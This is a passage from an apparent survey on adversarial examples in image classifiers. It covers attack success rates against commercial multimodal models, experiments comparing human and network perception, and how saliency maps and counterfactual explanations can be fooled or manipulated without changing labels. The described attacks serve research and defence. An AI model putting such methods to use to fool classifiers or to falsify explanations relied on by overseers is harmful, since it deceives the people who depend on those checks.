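In *One Attack to Fool Them All*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) attacked ten commercial models and succeeded in 77.1% of attempts on average. The rate was 77.2% for GPT-5.4, 81.6% for Claude-4.6 and 80.9% for Gemini-3.1. Two earlier attacks averaged 36.2% and 44.0% on the same models, so a low success rate with an older attack is weak evidence that a model is robust. Letting the models reason for longer before answering did not reliably protect them and sometimes increased the effect.

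In *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026) tested GPT-5, Gemini-3.5-Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Their highest success rate was 97%.

Making a model describe a particular scene is harder than making it err in any way at all, so these rates may understate how often a small perturbation could cause some error. The rates apply only to the versions tested. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released newer models, which may be more or less robust.

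## How human perceptual errors differ from the network's

People make visual errors too, and writers often compare adversarial examples to optical illusions. If the comparison were right, the altered panda would fool a network the way an illusion fools a person, and networks would only be easier to fool. Since 2018, researchers have tested this by showing people the images that change a network's label.

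### Illusions, ambiguous figures and glimpses

An illusion is an error that most people make in the same way under the same conditions. For example, a grey patch looks lighter on a dark background than on a light one, even to someone who knows the two patches are identical. An ambiguous figure can be seen in two ways, and someone who sees only the duck in the duck–rabbit drawing can usually find the rabbit after a hint. *Probing Human-Machine Perceptual Alignment with Semantically Ambiguous Images* (2026) compared people with machines on duck–rabbit and elephant–rabbit pictures, with 40 people choosing between the two labels. People also mislabel some of what they see when an ordinary photograph is shown for about a sixteenth of a second, but most of these errors disappear when they can look for longer.

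*Do Generative Priors Align with Human Naturalness Perception?* (2026) lists several studies in which networks reproduced some human visual illusions. Convolutional filters adapted to the statistics of natural images reproduce simple brightness illusions, and networks trained to rebuild pictures from their edges reproduce illusions in which a surface seems to fill with colour or brightness that isn't there. A model that works backwards from an image to a three-dimensional scene reproduces the hollow-face illusion, in which the inside of a mask seems to bulge outwards. A network can therefore share a human error when its training or design creates a similar cause for it.

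### An illusion that networks do not share

*Optical Illusion Exposes Blind Spot in AI Vision* (Neuroscience News, October 2026) reports on an illusion that affects people and monkeys but not current networks. The underlying study, *The macaque IT cortex but not current artificial vision networks encode object position…* (Yakubovskaya, Ramezanpour and colleagues, 2026), uses the motion aftereffect, in which a stationary object seems displaced in the opposite direction to movement that someone has been watching for a while.

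Twenty-two people watched stripes drift left or right for 30 seconds, with three-second repeats later on. They then saw a still picture of an object, such as a bear or a chair, for a tenth of a second and clicked where its centre had been. For the same picture, the clicks after leftward and rightward motion differed by an average of 0.33 degrees of visual angle, about 4% of the picture's width.

The researchers also recorded from the inferior temporal cortex of macaque monkeys, a late stage of the visual pathway important for recognising objects. They fitted a linear formula to estimate an object's position from activity recorded before the monkeys had watched any stripes, then applied it to activity recorded afterwards. The estimated positions differed by 0.84 degrees, in the same direction as the human clicks. Taken separately, only the shift after rightward motion was statistically significant.

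An ordinary image classifier has no memory of earlier pictures, so its design rules out this illusion. Yakubovskaya and colleagues therefore gave five image networks simulated fatigue, modeled on how the monkeys' neurons responded less and less to the stripes. The difference in position was below 0.002 degrees in all five. Two networks that process sequences are a better test, and their differences were 0.019 and −0.002 degrees. The shift appeared only when the researchers altered the networks' internal activity with a transformation calculated from the monkey recordings.

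People here make an error about where the bear is. It seems to have moved, but it still looks like a bear. With many networks, by contrast, moving a picture by one pixel can change the label they give it.

History and movement can also make human vision more reliable. Kar (2026) found in *Primate vision reveals a missing principle for robust dynamic AI* that people and monkey cortex performed well when an object's appearance was disrupted but its motion was preserved, while most video recognition networks did not. Networks trained to predict what happens next in a video did better.

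### Perturbed pictures seen at a glance

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) tested whether perturbations made for networks also affect people in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*. Nobody can compute an input gradient for a human brain, so they relied on perturbations transferring from networks to people. They computed each perturbation against ten convolutional networks at once, because a pattern that works on many networks is more likely to work on a system it wasn't computed for. They also put a blurring stage in front of each network to imitate the eye, which sees less detail away from the centre of gaze.

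Thirty-eight people took part, and each session used pictures from one of three pairs of categories: cats and dogs, spiders and snakes, or broccoli and cabbage. Each picture appeared for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by a rapid series of high-contrast random patterns that cut short further processing. The person then pressed one of two buttons. Each pixel value could change by up to 32 brightness steps, eight times the usual limit for photographs, so the perturbation was visible.

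A visible perturbation might cause errors simply by degrading the image. To control for this, the researchers also flipped each perturbation upside down before adding it, which keeps its size and texture but breaks its alignment with the object. In two networks that were not used to find the perturbations, the upright versions changed the label 57–89% of the time and the flipped versions less than 1.5%. People also made more errors with the upright versions.

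In another condition, both answers were wrong. For example, a person might see an airplane perturbed towards "dog" and have to choose between "cat" and "dog". In all three groups, people chose the perturbation's target category more than half the time. Damage to the picture can't explain this, because it wouldn't favour one wrong answer over the other.

*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with the same design and number of people. The upright perturbations raised the error rate modestly, by 4 to 9 percentage points (95% confidence interval), compared with the flipped ones.

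### Perturbed pictures with no time limit

Experiments that use short viewing times and strong perturbations don't show whether people are affected by the faint changes that first made adversarial examples surprising. Veerabadran and colleagues tested changes of 2, 4, 8 and 16 brightness steps and let people look for as long as they liked. Almost everyone would have named the original object if asked what the picture showed, so the researchers showed two altered copies of the same picture side by side and asked which looked more like a given category.

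They did this in three ways, with nearly 400 people in each experiment:

- Both copies came from a picture of a cat, for example, with one perturbed to raise a network's score for "cat" and the other to lower it. People chose the more cat-like copy.
- Both copies came from a picture of something else. One was perturbed towards "cat", and the other had the same perturbation mirrored left to right.
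- One copy was perturbed towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". In some blocks of trials people chose the more cat-like copy, and in others the more truck-like one.

The designs make up for weaknesses in one another. In the first, people might prefer the copy that looks sharper, and in the second, they might notice that one copy is more distorted. Neither tendency can explain the third result, because people chose differently between the same two pictures depending on the question.

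In all three experiments, people chose the networks' favoured copy slightly more than half of the time. Averaged over the four sizes of change, they chose it 53–55% of the time in the first experiment and 55–57% in the other two. This preference grew with the size of the change but was detectable even at two brightness steps.

Across pictures, a perturbation's effect on people correlated only weakly with its effect on a separate network, with correlations between 0.13 and 0.29. Perturbations made with vision transformers influenced people more than those made with convolutional networks. The transformer perturbations also followed the edges of objects more closely, and people tended to prefer the copy whose perturbation contained stronger edges.

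These results qualify the description of non-robust features as patterns that people do not see. Some of them weakly influence human choices, as expected if they are real regularities in photographs. However, the perturbations were again made using a group of networks, which favours patterns that many networks share. Nakkiran's perturbations affected only one network, and other networks learned nothing from them, so they would probably influence people even less.

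### Slightly biased or fooled

In the third experiment, with changes of two brightness steps, people's choices agreed with the perturbation on 52% of trials. A network that had played no part in making the perturbations agreed on 85.3%. A person who followed the perturbation on 4% of trials and guessed on the rest would score 52%. By the same arithmetic, the network's score corresponds to following it on about 71% of trials.

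Unlike the network, which loses the original label altogether, people usually still recognize an altered vase as a vase and don't call it a cat. People made relatively few errors when Veerabadran and colleagues asked them to classify single perturbed pictures, even at 16 brightness steps. Elsayed and Mozer (2024), in *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too*, explain that people still see the original object clearly and usually feel that their choice between the copies is arbitrary.

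The word "fool" in the title of the 2018 paper therefore applies only to "time-limited" humans. The perturbations caused some wrong decisions when people were hurried. Elsayed and colleagues used the judgement of a person with unlimited time as the standard for what each picture showed.

### Guessing the machine's label

Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, tested whether people can tell which wrong label a network will give an image. Five of their eight experiments used "fooling images", patterns that show no ordinary object but that a network labels with high confidence. One is a round golden blob that AlexNet labels a bagel. The researchers told people that a machine had named each picture and asked them to guess the name it gave.

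In the first experiment, people chose between the network's label and one taken at random from another picture, and they picked the network's label 74% of the time. For most of the other experiments, Zhou and Firestone emphasised the share of people who did better than chance, which was between 81% and 91%. They concluded that human intuition is a reliable guide to how machines will classify even these images.

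Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalysed the data and objected that the share of people who scored above chance doesn't measure how often people agreed with the network. With 48 labels to choose from, a guesser matches the network on one of 48 pictures on average, so someone who matched it twice counted as above chance. By this method, about 45% of blindfolded people would count as agreeing with the network. The table compares the original measure with the average agreement that Dujmović and colleagues calculated.

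| What people did | People above chance | Average agreement | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the network's label or a random one | 98% | 74.2% | 50% |
| Chose the network's first or second label | 91% | 61.6% | 50% |
| Guessed the network's label from 48 | 88% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Named the picture themselves, from 48 labels | 90% | 10.0% | 2.1% |
| Matched a label to one of eight pictures resembling television static | 81% | 29.0% | 12.5% |
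| Guessed the wrong digit the network saw | 89% | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| Guessed the label of a photograph with a noisy patch in one corner | 87% | 73.5% | 50% |
| Guessed the label of an object with an altered surface | 83% | 59.6% | 50% |

Both columns are correct, but they measure different things. The first shows that agreement above chance was widespread. The second shows that with 48 labels, people disagreed with the network on nine pictures out of ten. None of the 335 people in those two experiments agreed with it on even half of the pictures.

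Dujmović and colleagues then tested where the remaining agreement came from. One fooling image contains a fluorescent orange curve, which the network labels a volcano. "Volcano" is an easy guess when the other options are unrelated objects, but much harder when they are a lighter, a missile and a table lamp, which can also contain a glowing curve. For ten such pictures with four options each, people chose the network's label 49.8% of the time when the other labels were random and 28.5% when they were chosen to fit the image too. Guessing would give 25%. The network gave its labels more than 99% confidence with all 1,000 of its categories available.

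Agreement between people and the networks also depended on which images were chosen. For the same ten categories, agreement was well above chance on the fooling images that people had rated most typical and below chance on the least typical ones. When the researchers made their own static-like images, agreement was at chance, and no single image rose above it. Selecting images that at least nine of ten networks labelled alike didn't raise agreement either. When given competing labels, people agreed with one another more than with the networks.

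The two groups also disagree about faint perturbations. Zhou and Firestone doubted that anyone could find the gibbon in the altered panda, but they attributed this to the limits of the eye and the screen, not to how people recognise objects. Dujmović and colleagues replied that eyesight can't be the main explanation, because networks also misclassify objects after plainly visible changes to their colour or pose. Zhou and Firestone have a point about the panda, since the change was too small to alter an ordinary 8-bit image file. The orange curve is a better test of recognition, since everyone can see it but only the network labels the image a volcano because of it.

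Zhou and Firestone point out that a cloud can look like a dog without appearing to be one, a distinction that fits both sets of results. People separate these two judgements, but a classifier has to give every image its best-matching label. Asking people to guess that label makes them report what the image resembles, so their success shows that they can find some of the same resemblances as the classifier, but not that they would make the same mistake.

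### Changing what people see with a robust network

Adversarially trained networks tend to have gradients that people can interpret, so perturbations made with them might affect people more than those made with ordinary networks. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) compared perturbations from an ordinary ResNet-50 with those from adversarially trained copies. People saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose among nine categories, such as dog, bird and crab.

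The largest change had a Euclidean length of 30, nearly five times the longest change that the usual limit of 4/255 allows. Spread evenly over the image's 150,528 values, it would change each value by about 20 brightness steps. Random changes of this length have little effect on what people see, and the perturbations from the ordinary network also had little effect. Perturbations from a network trained to resist changes of length 3 stopped people from choosing the original category about 90% of the time.

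The perturbations could also steer people towards a chosen category. At the same length, they led people to report the target 60% of the time, compared with 11% expected from guessing. Blending in part of a real photograph of the target had no such effect within this limit. The results changed little when viewing times varied between 100 and 800 milliseconds, so they don't depend on rushing people, unlike those of the 2018 experiment.

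The effect on people is far more than a slight bias, but they aren't quite being fooled, because the altered dog picture contains visible parts of a bird, and someone who calls it a bird is describing what is now there. Since the person's label changes too, these pictures are not adversarial examples. They show that small but well-directed changes can alter a picture's content for people, and that a robust network can find such changes. People still needed a change about twice as large as a second robust network did to be disrupted equally.

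### Single sites in a monkey's visual cortex

People may keep their labels steady even though the neurons that support recognition are sensitive to small changes. Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations*, measured this in the inferior temporal cortex of a monkey with implanted electrodes. For each of 21 recording sites they estimated

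average over pictures x of [ largest |r(x) − r(x + δ)| within the budget ] ÷ σ

Here r is the site's response to a picture, δ is the perturbation, and σ is how much the response normally varies across unaltered pictures. Dividing by σ makes a neuron's firing rate comparable with the output of a network unit.

The researchers had no gradient for the brain, so they trained a network to predict each site's responses and attacked that network. They showed the resulting pictures to the monkey, used the recorded responses to improve the network, and repeated this over six days. At the smallest budget, the changes in response were 2.7 times as large on the sixth day as on the second.

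The sites were about ten times less sensitive than units in an ordinary ResNet-50, but slightly more sensitive than units in two adversarially trained networks. The second gap may be wider than measured, because the attack on the brain used an imperfect model while the attacks on the networks used exact gradients. Sites responded even to a change of length 1, which people can barely notice and which is smaller than the change from turning one pixel from black to white. With changes of length 10, pictures from a site's least preferred category drove it to 310 spikes per second on average, compared with 216 for pictures from its most preferred categories.

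The pictures that produced the strongest responses at a site usually didn't look like its preferred category, so a site's response can't be treated as a category label. Guo and colleagues aimed each perturbation at a single site, but recognition depends on many neurons together, so a change that disturbs one site need not disturb what the animal recognises. The result does rule out the simplest explanation of human stability, that every neuron in the pathway ignores small changes.

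Researchers now also use such attacks to compare models of the brain. *Parametric Neural Control Differentiates Top Neural Network Models of Primate Visual Cortex* (Kempner Institute, 2026) reports that leading models that had seemed to predict brain activity equally well differed when researchers used them to create images for controlling neurons in monkeys.

### Images on which robust networks disagree

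The experiments with robust networks suggest that these networks and people respond to many of the same things. Reznik and colleagues tested whether the networks and people also put the boundaries between categories in the same place. They used four adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers, two convolutional networks and two transformers, and searched for images to which two of the classifiers gave different labels with high confidence.

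For each image they chose two networks, f and g, and two categories, A and B. They then searched for a picture x that minimised

−log f(A | x) − log g(B | x)

where f(A | x) is the percentage, written as a fraction, that network f gives category A. The sum is near zero only if f is almost certain of A while g is almost certain of B. The search ran over the inputs of BigGAN, a network that turns a list of numbers into a picture, so that the results would contain object-like forms and not just noise. It compared batches of candidates and used no gradients, so a hidden gradient could not mislead it.

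The experiment used 1,008 images, three for each combination of six pairs of networks and 56 ordered pairs of categories. The eight categories included frog, lion, race car and container ship. Sixty people judged 168 images each, choosing between A and B and reporting whether they were certain, hesitating or guessing. Each image was judged by ten people.

| Comparison | Agreement |
|---|---|
| One of the four networks and a person, on images made to target that network | 48.6–51.3% |
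| The majority of the other nine people and a person, on the same images | 85.0–86.8% |
| One of the four networks and a person, on images made for other pairs | 64.6–72.0% |
| 17 further robust networks and a person, all images | 67.3% on average |
| Two people, all images | 81.3% on average |

The four networks' average in the first row had to be about 50%, because the two targeted networks always favour different answers and a person can choose only between those two, so every response matches exactly one of them. But the matches didn't have to be spread evenly across the four networks. If people's choices had followed one network's percentages, that network would have agreed with them on 85.5–87.9% of its images, as Reznik and colleagues showed by simulation, and the others would have scored lower. The even split means that none of the four was noticeably closer to people than the rest.

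Even on images that all ten people labelled the same way, the networks agreed with them between 45.3% and 54.5% of the time, so unclear images don't explain the disagreement. When the researchers also took confidence into account, the two convolutional networks showed a weak positive relation to human judgements, at 0.10 and 0.15 on a scale from −1 to 1, and the transformers showed no statistically significant relation.

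Reznik and colleagues point out that this test treats people and networks unequally. The search targeted particular networks, and nobody can optimise images against an individual person's visual system in the same way. Each person may have weaknesses of their own that such a search would reveal, but the experiment can't show whether they do.

The comparison with the 17 further networks is fairer, because the search had targeted neither them nor the participants. These networks agreed with people 14 percentage points less often than people agreed with one another. Some of this gap may come from the search, since images made to cause one set of ImageNet classifiers to disagree may transfer to others trained on the same photographs. But transfer alone wouldn't make a network respond as people do to the images people found easy. Among the 17, networks with higher ordinary or robust accuracy didn't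 agree with people more often, though a sample of that size could miss a moderate relationship.

This is compatible with Gaziv and colleagues' success in changing what people see in a picture. They used a robust network's gradient to alter a picture slightly, and people's labels often changed with the network's. Adversarial training constrains a network's labels only for images close to its training photographs, whereas the BigGAN images could be anything the generator can produce. Two systems can also respond to many of the same patterns but weigh them differently when the patterns conflict.

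### What people know about their own judgements

Psychologists have good evidence that people can't reliably say why they chose a label, either. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, 1977) describes shoppers who compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row and chose the best. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left, and explained their choice by the quality of the stockings. Nobody mentioned the position, and nearly everyone denied that it could have mattered.

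In a study of what is now called choice blindness, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues (2005) asked people which of two photographed faces they found more attractive. The researchers then handed them the chosen photograph and asked for their reasons, but sometimes used sleight of hand to swap in the other one. People noticed only about a quarter of the swaps. When they missed a swap, they explained why they had preferred the face they had rejected, sometimes by pointing to a detail that only that face had.

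With the perturbed vases, people chose the copy the networks favoured slightly more often than chance would predict, but they usually felt that they were choosing at random. Neither they nor the experimenters could have named the pattern that influenced the choices.

People have some knowledge of how reliable their answers are. In the experiment by Reznik and colleagues, a person's answer matched the majority answer of the other participants about 86% of the time overall, and about 93% of the time when that person had said "certain". The networks were also highly confident on these images, but people chose the other answer half of the time.

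Researchers study human and network errors with different tools. With a network, they can compute the gradient exactly, show it the same picture a million times, and change one unit to see what happens to the label. Guo and colleagues needed six days of recording to approximate the gradient for 21 sites in one monkey. The most useful way to study people's errors is to compare their answers with other people's. In the BigGAN experiment, pairs of participants gave the same answer 81% of the time without having to state a rule for telling a frog from a lion, while pairs of the 17 robust networks agreed only 67% of the time.

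## Why heat maps and other explanations made after the decision miss the reason

A doctor or engineer often wants to know why a network gave one particular label. They usually turn to a post-hoc explanation, which a separate procedure computes after training from a model that wasn't designed to be interpretable. The panda photograph and its near-identical copy labelled "gibbon" are a hard test for such procedures. A useful explanation should differ between the two pictures and help a person predict the labels of other pictures.

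### What the methods compute

Most post-hoc methods for images produce a heat map, which gives each pixel or region a number for its importance and shows the numbers as colours. The simplest is the gradient map:

E(x) = ∂S/∂x

Here S is the category's logit, so the map shows the input gradient. It doesn't show how much each input value contributed to the image's current score.

Integrated gradients addresses that by comparing the picture x with a baseline b, often a black picture:

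Eᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂S/∂xᵢ (b + t(x − b)) dt

For each input value, the method averages the slope of S along the straight path from b to x, then multiplies that average by the total change in the value. The results add up to S(x) − S(b), a property called completeness.

Grad-CAM works on the last convolutional layer, where each feature k has a grid of activity Aᵏ. It averages the slope of S with respect to Aᵏ over the grid to get a weight αₖ, then computes ReLU(α₁A¹ + α₂A² + …). In a ResNet-50 this grid has only 7 × 7 positions, each covering a block of 32 × 32 pixels, so the map can separate the animal from the bamboo but can't distinguish neighboring pixels.

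LIME makes many altered copies of the picture, records the network's score for each, fits a weighted sum to the results, and presents the weights as the explanation.

SHAP borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a payment among players. Let v(J) be the average score when the features in the set J keep their values and the others take values from other data. With d features, the importance of feature j is

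Φⱼ = sum over sets J without j of [ |J|! (d − |J| − 1)! / d! ] × ( v(J with j) − v(J) )

Suppose a picture has two parts, an animal and a background. The average score is 1 with neither part fixed, 6 with only the animal fixed, 2 with only the background fixed, and 9 with both fixed. Adding the animal raises the score by 5 without the background and by 7 with it, so the animal gets the average, 6. The background gets the average of 1 and 3, which is 2. An image with 150,528 values has far too many sets of values to try, so the software blocks out groups of pixels and approximates these averages.

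### The same pair of pictures, explained

In the earlier linear example, moving every value by one brightness step changed the gap between the "gibbon" and "panda" scores from −0.3 to +0.29. The gradient of a linear score is the same list of weights for every picture, so the two copies have identical gradient maps even though their labels differ.

Integrated gradients does little better here. With a black baseline and a weight of 0.001, a value at half brightness contributes 0.0005. The perturbation changes that contribution by about 0.000004, or 0.8%. The sum of the map changes sign, as completeness requires, but the two maps look the same.

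A deep network isn't linear, so its maps can differ between the copies. The maps also depend on choices that most users never see. In their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) trace many disagreements between methods to such choices, including the baseline and the meaning of an "absent" feature. With a black baseline, for example, integrated gradients gives zero importance to every black pixel, because the pixel's difference from the baseline, xᵢ − bᵢ, is zero. A panda's black eye patches would get almost no credit even if the network relied on them heavily. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5 (1 means the same order of importance and 0 means no relation).

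Even a correct heat map shows only which part of the input influenced the network, without showing which property of that part mattered. *Signal or noise?*, a study of networks that classify heart traces, gives the example of a map that highlights the T-wave, one of the bumps in the trace of each heartbeat. The network might be responding to the wave's height, shape or timing, and a doctor needs to know which. In the same study, models trained on the same data from different random seeds were all accurate, but their maps correlated at only 0.52 on average.

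A map can also mislead a reader who takes every highlighted pixel as evidence for the category, even when the network does use those pixels. Suppose one pixel holds the useful signal plus the glare of a lamp, and another holds only the glare. The best classifier subtracts the second pixel from the first, so the second gets a large weight although it has no relation to the label. Statisticians call it a suppressor variable. *Explainable AI needs formalization* lists gradients, integrated gradients, LIME, SHAP and counterfactuals among the methods that give importance to such variables.

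### The nearest counterfactual is an adversarial example

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the decision, such as "if your income had been £5,000 higher, you would have got the loan". It looks better suited to the panda pair than a heat map, because it is about the difference between two labels.

*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), which popularised the idea for automated decisions, finds the new input x′ by minimising

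λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where y′ is the desired output and d measures distance. The weight λ increases until the output is close enough to y′. Like the formula Szegedy and colleagues used to find adversarial examples, this one has a term that keeps x′ near x and a term that pushes it towards the chosen label. *Semantics and explanation* (2020) writes the two searches as the same constrained problem, and the 2017 paper itself calls the smallest adversarial change "a counterfactual by a different name".

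For the panda, the nearest counterfactual is therefore likely to be the noise. The statement "The network would have answered 'gibbon' if these 150,528 values had each moved slightly in this pattern" is true and has the right form for an explanation, but no person can use it.

Counterfactuals work much better when there are few inputs and each has a meaning. In the 2017 paper, a small network was trained to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam score. Some counterfactuals for black students changed their race, while those for white students did not, which is evidence that the network's predictions depended on race. But as the paper points out, a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged doesn't show that race was irrelevant, because it describes only one of many ways to change the result.

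One proposed remedy is a different distance:

d(x, x′) = sum over k of |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

MADₖ measures how much input k typically varies in the data. This distance favours changing a few inputs, and it penalises a change more heavily if the input rarely varies. The heavier penalty is of limited help with photographs because the formula treats pixels one at a time. The fine checkerboard in Tanay and Griffin's account hardly varies between photographs, but each pixel in it varies a great deal.

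Another remedy is to accept only realistic images as counterfactuals. The 2017 paper suggests that adversarial images fall slightly outside the space of real images, and concludes that researchers must describe that space better before they can rely on counterfactuals for photographs. *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples* (2021) notes that some methods for generating counterfactuals and adversarial examples already restrict their searches to realistic images.

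However, a search that has to produce a believable animal might lengthen the panda's arms and remove its eye patches until the label became "gibbon". A person could understand that picture, but it would not explain why the altered copy got the same label with its eye patches intact. For a fragile network, the nearest counterfactual is usually unreadable, so a search limited to readable ones usually finds one that is farther away.

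### Maps that barely depend on the network

Heat maps often look convincing because they outline the object. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested whether the outlines depend on what the network has learned. They replaced the weights of a trained Inception v3 network with random ones in 17 stages, working from the output back towards the input, and recomputed the maps after each stage. By the end the network could no longer recognise a bird, so a map that explained why it had recognised one should have changed completely.

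Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative slopes while computing the gradient, failed outright because it produced almost the same map at every stage. A combination of it with Grad-CAM failed for the same reason. Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM passed because their maps changed.

In the integrated gradients maps, the shape of the bird was still visible after many layers had been randomised. But the rank correlation with the original map, counting positive and negative importance separately, fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports the same drop after randomising only the last layer. The bird stays visible because the method multiplies slopes by pixel values, so the map still contains traces of the photograph even when the slopes are meaningless.

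Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on digits and clothing pictures with shuffled labels. These networks memorised more than 95% of their training labels but did no better than chance on new pictures. Guided Backpropagation still gave positive importance to most of a digit, and the digit was still clearly visible in maps made with integrated gradients. An analyst who looked only at the maps could easily have accepted them as explanations.

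The researchers compared the failing methods to an edge detector, a simple filter that marks sharp changes in brightness and uses no trained model. A convolutional layer with random weights can also highlight edges. The same units are active around every pixel in a uniform area, so the slopes there are alike, but a different set of units is active at an edge, which makes the slopes there stand out. People then see an outlined bird and assume the outline is why the network labeled the image "bird".

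To pass these tests, a method's maps only have to depend on the weights and the labels, so passing doesn't show that anyone can learn something true from the maps.

### Maps that move while the label stays

If heat maps showed a stable reason, two pictures that look the same and get the same label should have similar maps. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, searched for pairs that break this rule. For a picture x and a map I(x), they looked for the δ that maximises

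difference between I(x) and I(x + δ), with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε and the label unchanged

This adversarial attack targets the heat map. It ran for 300 steps on each of 512 ImageNet photographs that SqueezeNet, a small network, had labelled correctly. With a limit of 8, it moved the area marked as most important in a picture labelled "trailer truck" from the truck to a cloud above it.

Random noise alone changed the details of the heat maps. When it moved every value in the image up or down by 8, fewer than 30% of the 1,000 most important pixels stayed in the top 1,000 for each of the three methods tested. The maps mostly kept their overall shape, so the noise would mislead someone less if they looked only for the general area. Integrated gradients was the hardest of the three methods to attack.

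The same weakness affects explanations that point to training examples. Influence functions estimate which training images most influenced a prediction. For a picture of a sunflower, the top-ranked images were at first similar sunflowers. An invisible change to the picture made the network even more confident in the label "sunflower", but the top-ranked images were now pink and red roses.

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, went further and chose the new map in advance. With h for the map, g for the network's output and hᵗ for the desired map, they minimised

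‖h(x′) − hᵗ‖² + γ‖g(x′) − g(x)‖²

The first term moves the heat map towards the target map, and the second keeps the network's output close to the original. The test used 100 images for each of six explanation methods, with a VGG-16 network. A picture of a dog produced the heat map of a cat, and another picture produced a map that spelled out "this explanation was manipulated". No label changed, and the outputs typically changed by only about 0.001.

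"Explanations Can Be Manipulated and Geometry Is to Blame" attributes the changes in heat maps to the shape of the surface on which the network's output is constant. The gradient is perpendicular to this surface, so where the surface bends sharply, a small move along it can greatly change the gradient's direction while the output stays the same. The angle of that change can't exceed the largest curvature times the distance moved. A ReLU network's surface is made of flat pieces joined at kinks, where the curvature is infinite, so this bound gives no useful limit.

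The researchers therefore replaced ReLU with a smooth function when they computed the maps. This largely restored the original maps and made new attacks harder. But the new maps describe the smoothed network rather than the original network that assigned the label.

Ghorbani and colleagues defend the methods by noting that a gradient map is supposed to give the slopes at one picture, and does so correctly both before and after the perturbation. The maps differ because the network's slopes differ. Sotoudeh and Thakur also found that the slopes changed when they followed them from an image to its FGSM copy. Each map is therefore accurate, but only for a region so small that it may not include the next near-identical picture.

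Protecting a network's label against small changes to the image wouldn't necessarily protect the heat map. For 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, Ghorbani and colleagues compared the direction of pixel changes that alters the map fastest with the one that alters the network's score fastest, and found that the two can be at right angles.

### Why adding up correctly is not enough

SHAP and integrated gradients have a reputation for reliability because they satisfy mathematical axioms. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that two of these axioms, completeness and linearity, help make the methods unreliable. Linearity requires that if a model adds up separate functions of its inputs, each input gets the importance it would get on its own.

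A single pixel shows the difficulty. Let its brightness be 0.6 and the baseline 0, and consider two models:

- Model A's score rises steadily from 0 at the baseline to 0.3 at brightness 0.6, and keeps rising.
- Model B's score rises from 0 to 0.5 at brightness 0.4, then falls, passing 0.3 at brightness 0.6.

Completeness requires the pixels' importances to add up to the difference between the model's scores for a baseline image and the actual image. Under this rule, the pixel has an importance of 0.3 in both models. But brightening it slightly raises the score in A and lowers it in B. The importance depends on the scores for those two images, so it doesn't show how the score would respond to a small change in the actual image.

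Bilodeau and colleagues generalised this. Choose any behaviour of the model near x and any importance value. If the class of models is rich enough to include piecewise linear functions, as neural networks are, it contains a model with both. Now suppose someone uses the importance to decide between two possible behaviours, such as a rising and a falling score. Let sensitivity be the chance of detecting the second behaviour when it is there, and specificity the chance of not reporting it when it is absent, each for the least favourable model. Then

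sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

Tossing a coin gives exactly 1.

A worst case may be rare, so the researchers also tested trained networks, ten on each of five tabular datasets and three image datasets (MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10). They tried to predict from the explanations whether raising an input would raise the output, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that input. With SHAP and integrated gradients, accuracy was close to chance almost everywhere. Plain gradients, LIME and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, sometimes did much better on the tabular data. On images, all of the methods were close to chance.

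The image test was demanding because it changed one pixel at a time, by up to 10% of its range, whereas people usually read heat maps by region. It is good evidence against the fine detail in the maps, but weaker evidence against readings of whole regions, such as "the animal, not the bamboo". The theorem also has an exception for small enough changes to an input, where the plain gradient always gives the correct answer to the sensitivity question.

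Bilodeau and colleagues recommend testing the model directly, by changing the input many times and recording the output. They calculate that about 20,000 evaluations would be enough to test whether a model responds to a 10-pixel watermark, with no false alarms and more than 90% of real effects detected, provided the output can't change faster than a known rate. The number of evaluations needed grows exponentially with the number of pixels, so the method suits a specific question about a small patch but can't map a network's behavior on all the images close to a photograph.

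### When an explanation says something about other inputs

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, ask what anyone could validly conclude from an explanation, however cleverly they used it. Their definition takes four steps:

1. Start with a class F of functions that the model might be, given what the user knows about it.
2. Learn the model's output at x₀. Only the functions in F with that output remain. Call them F_predict.
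3. Learn the explanation at x₀. Only the functions that also fit the explanation remain. Call them F_explain.
4. Draw a random sample S of other inputs, and compare the sets of outputs that the two groups can produce on it.

The explanation is informative if it rules out some behaviour at other inputs that the output at x₀ alone allows. Formally, this means that, with some positive probability, F_explain can produce fewer combinations of outputs on S than F_predict can.

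If a model is known to be linear, its output and gradient at a single point x₀ determine the function everywhere. If the model could instead be a linear function with wiggles added, however small, the gradient at x₀ becomes completely uninformative, because the wiggles can give the function any slope there while hardly changing its output.

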